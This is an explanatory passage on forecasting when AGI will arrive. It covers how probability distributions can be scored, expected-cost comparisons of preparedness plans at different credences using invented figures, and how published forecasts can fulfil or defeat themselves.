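A full probability distribution commits its owner to a testable forecast, even when it is wide. The objection that wide forecasts avoid commitment is fair for a bare range, because someone who says "between 2027 and 2100" will probably never have to admit a mistake. With distributions, suppose one person gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2031 and another gives it 80%. If it arrives by then, the result favours the second person by 4 to 1, and if it doesn't, it favours the first by the same amount.

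The objection is stronger when people use uncertainty to justify what they already wanted to do. A minister who hears that AGI could arrive at any time from 2028 to 2060 might pick 2060 as a credible date and do nothing. A wide distribution should also change when evidence arrives. Someone whose timeline didn't change after METR's report should be able to explain why.

### Acting on a low credence

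80,000 Hours compares the disagreement about AGI to a disagreement about an aeroplane that 30% of experts say will explode. Passengers would be foolish to board just because the experts hadn't reached a consensus. The comparison is persuasive partly because waiting for another flight requires little sacrifice, while preparing for AGI can require much more.

Suppose AGI by 2034 would do $1 billion of damage to an unprepared country. A basic plan costs $20 million and reduces the damage to $600 million. A full plan costs $200 million and prevents all of it. The expected cost of each choice is the price of the plan plus the probability of AGI times the remaining damage. (All the figures are invented.)

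| Credence in AGI by 2034 | No plan | Basic plan | Full plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100m | $80m | $200m |
| 29% | $290m | $194m | $200m |
| 33% | $330m | $218m | $200m |
| 60% | $600m | $380m | $200m |

At a credence of 10%, the basic plan is the best choice, even though the government thinks AGI by 2034 is very unlikely. The plan is worth having at any credence above 5%, and the forecasts from LEAP, the survey and Metaculus are all above that, so the reader doesn't need to settle which is right. The full plan is better than the basic one only above 30%. Choosing between the two plans therefore depends on whether her sources combine to 29% or 33%, so she should recheck her weights.

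Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of argument can justify almost any precaution if the possible disaster is big enough. Preparing can also do harm that is easy to miss, such as rules that small companies can't afford to follow, or research that nobody starts. If hidden harms added $25 million to the cost of the basic plan, it would be worth having only at a credence above about 11%, and a 10% credence would no longer justify it. Sarma and colleagues favour measures that are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as hiring government staff who can evaluate AI systems. They want governments to say openly which other measures depend on AGI arriving early, and to review those as evidence comes in.

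The possibility of late AGI matters to decisions too. If a research degree takes five years and there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive first and make it useless, the degree keeps 80% of its expected value. A person who dropped every long project because of that 20% chance would be acting as if it were close to 100%.

Actions are an unreliable guide to beliefs because a low credence can justify a large precaution. A government that drafts an emergency plan for AGI may think there is only a 10% chance that AGI will arrive soon enough for the plan to matter. A company that spends billions on data centres may be guarding against a rival building AGI first.

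### Forecasts that change what they predict

A widely believed forecast of AGI can affect when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may bring AGI closer. They compare this to Moore's Law, which Gordon Moore himself called "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". It began as his observation about the pace of progress in computer chips. The industry then used it as a baseline for its plans, and companies believed they would fall behind if they didn't match it.

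A forecast can also become less accurate because people react to it. Suppose AGI by 2030 would have a 50% chance if nobody published a forecast, but governments respond to a widely believed forecast by slowing development, which lowers the chance by four percentage points for every ten points in the forecast. Publishing 50% would reduce the true chance to 30%, while publishing 30% would reduce it to 38%. The only forecast that stays correct after governments react is about 36%, since 50 − 0.4 × 36 is also about 36.

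Forecasters rarely know how strongly people will react to a forecast, so many of them make it conditional, for example by assuming no deliberate slowdown. A widely read forecast may itself make a slowdown more likely, though. If a slowdown follows, AGI may arrive later than the forecasters said, but that wouldn't show that their conditional forecast was wrong.
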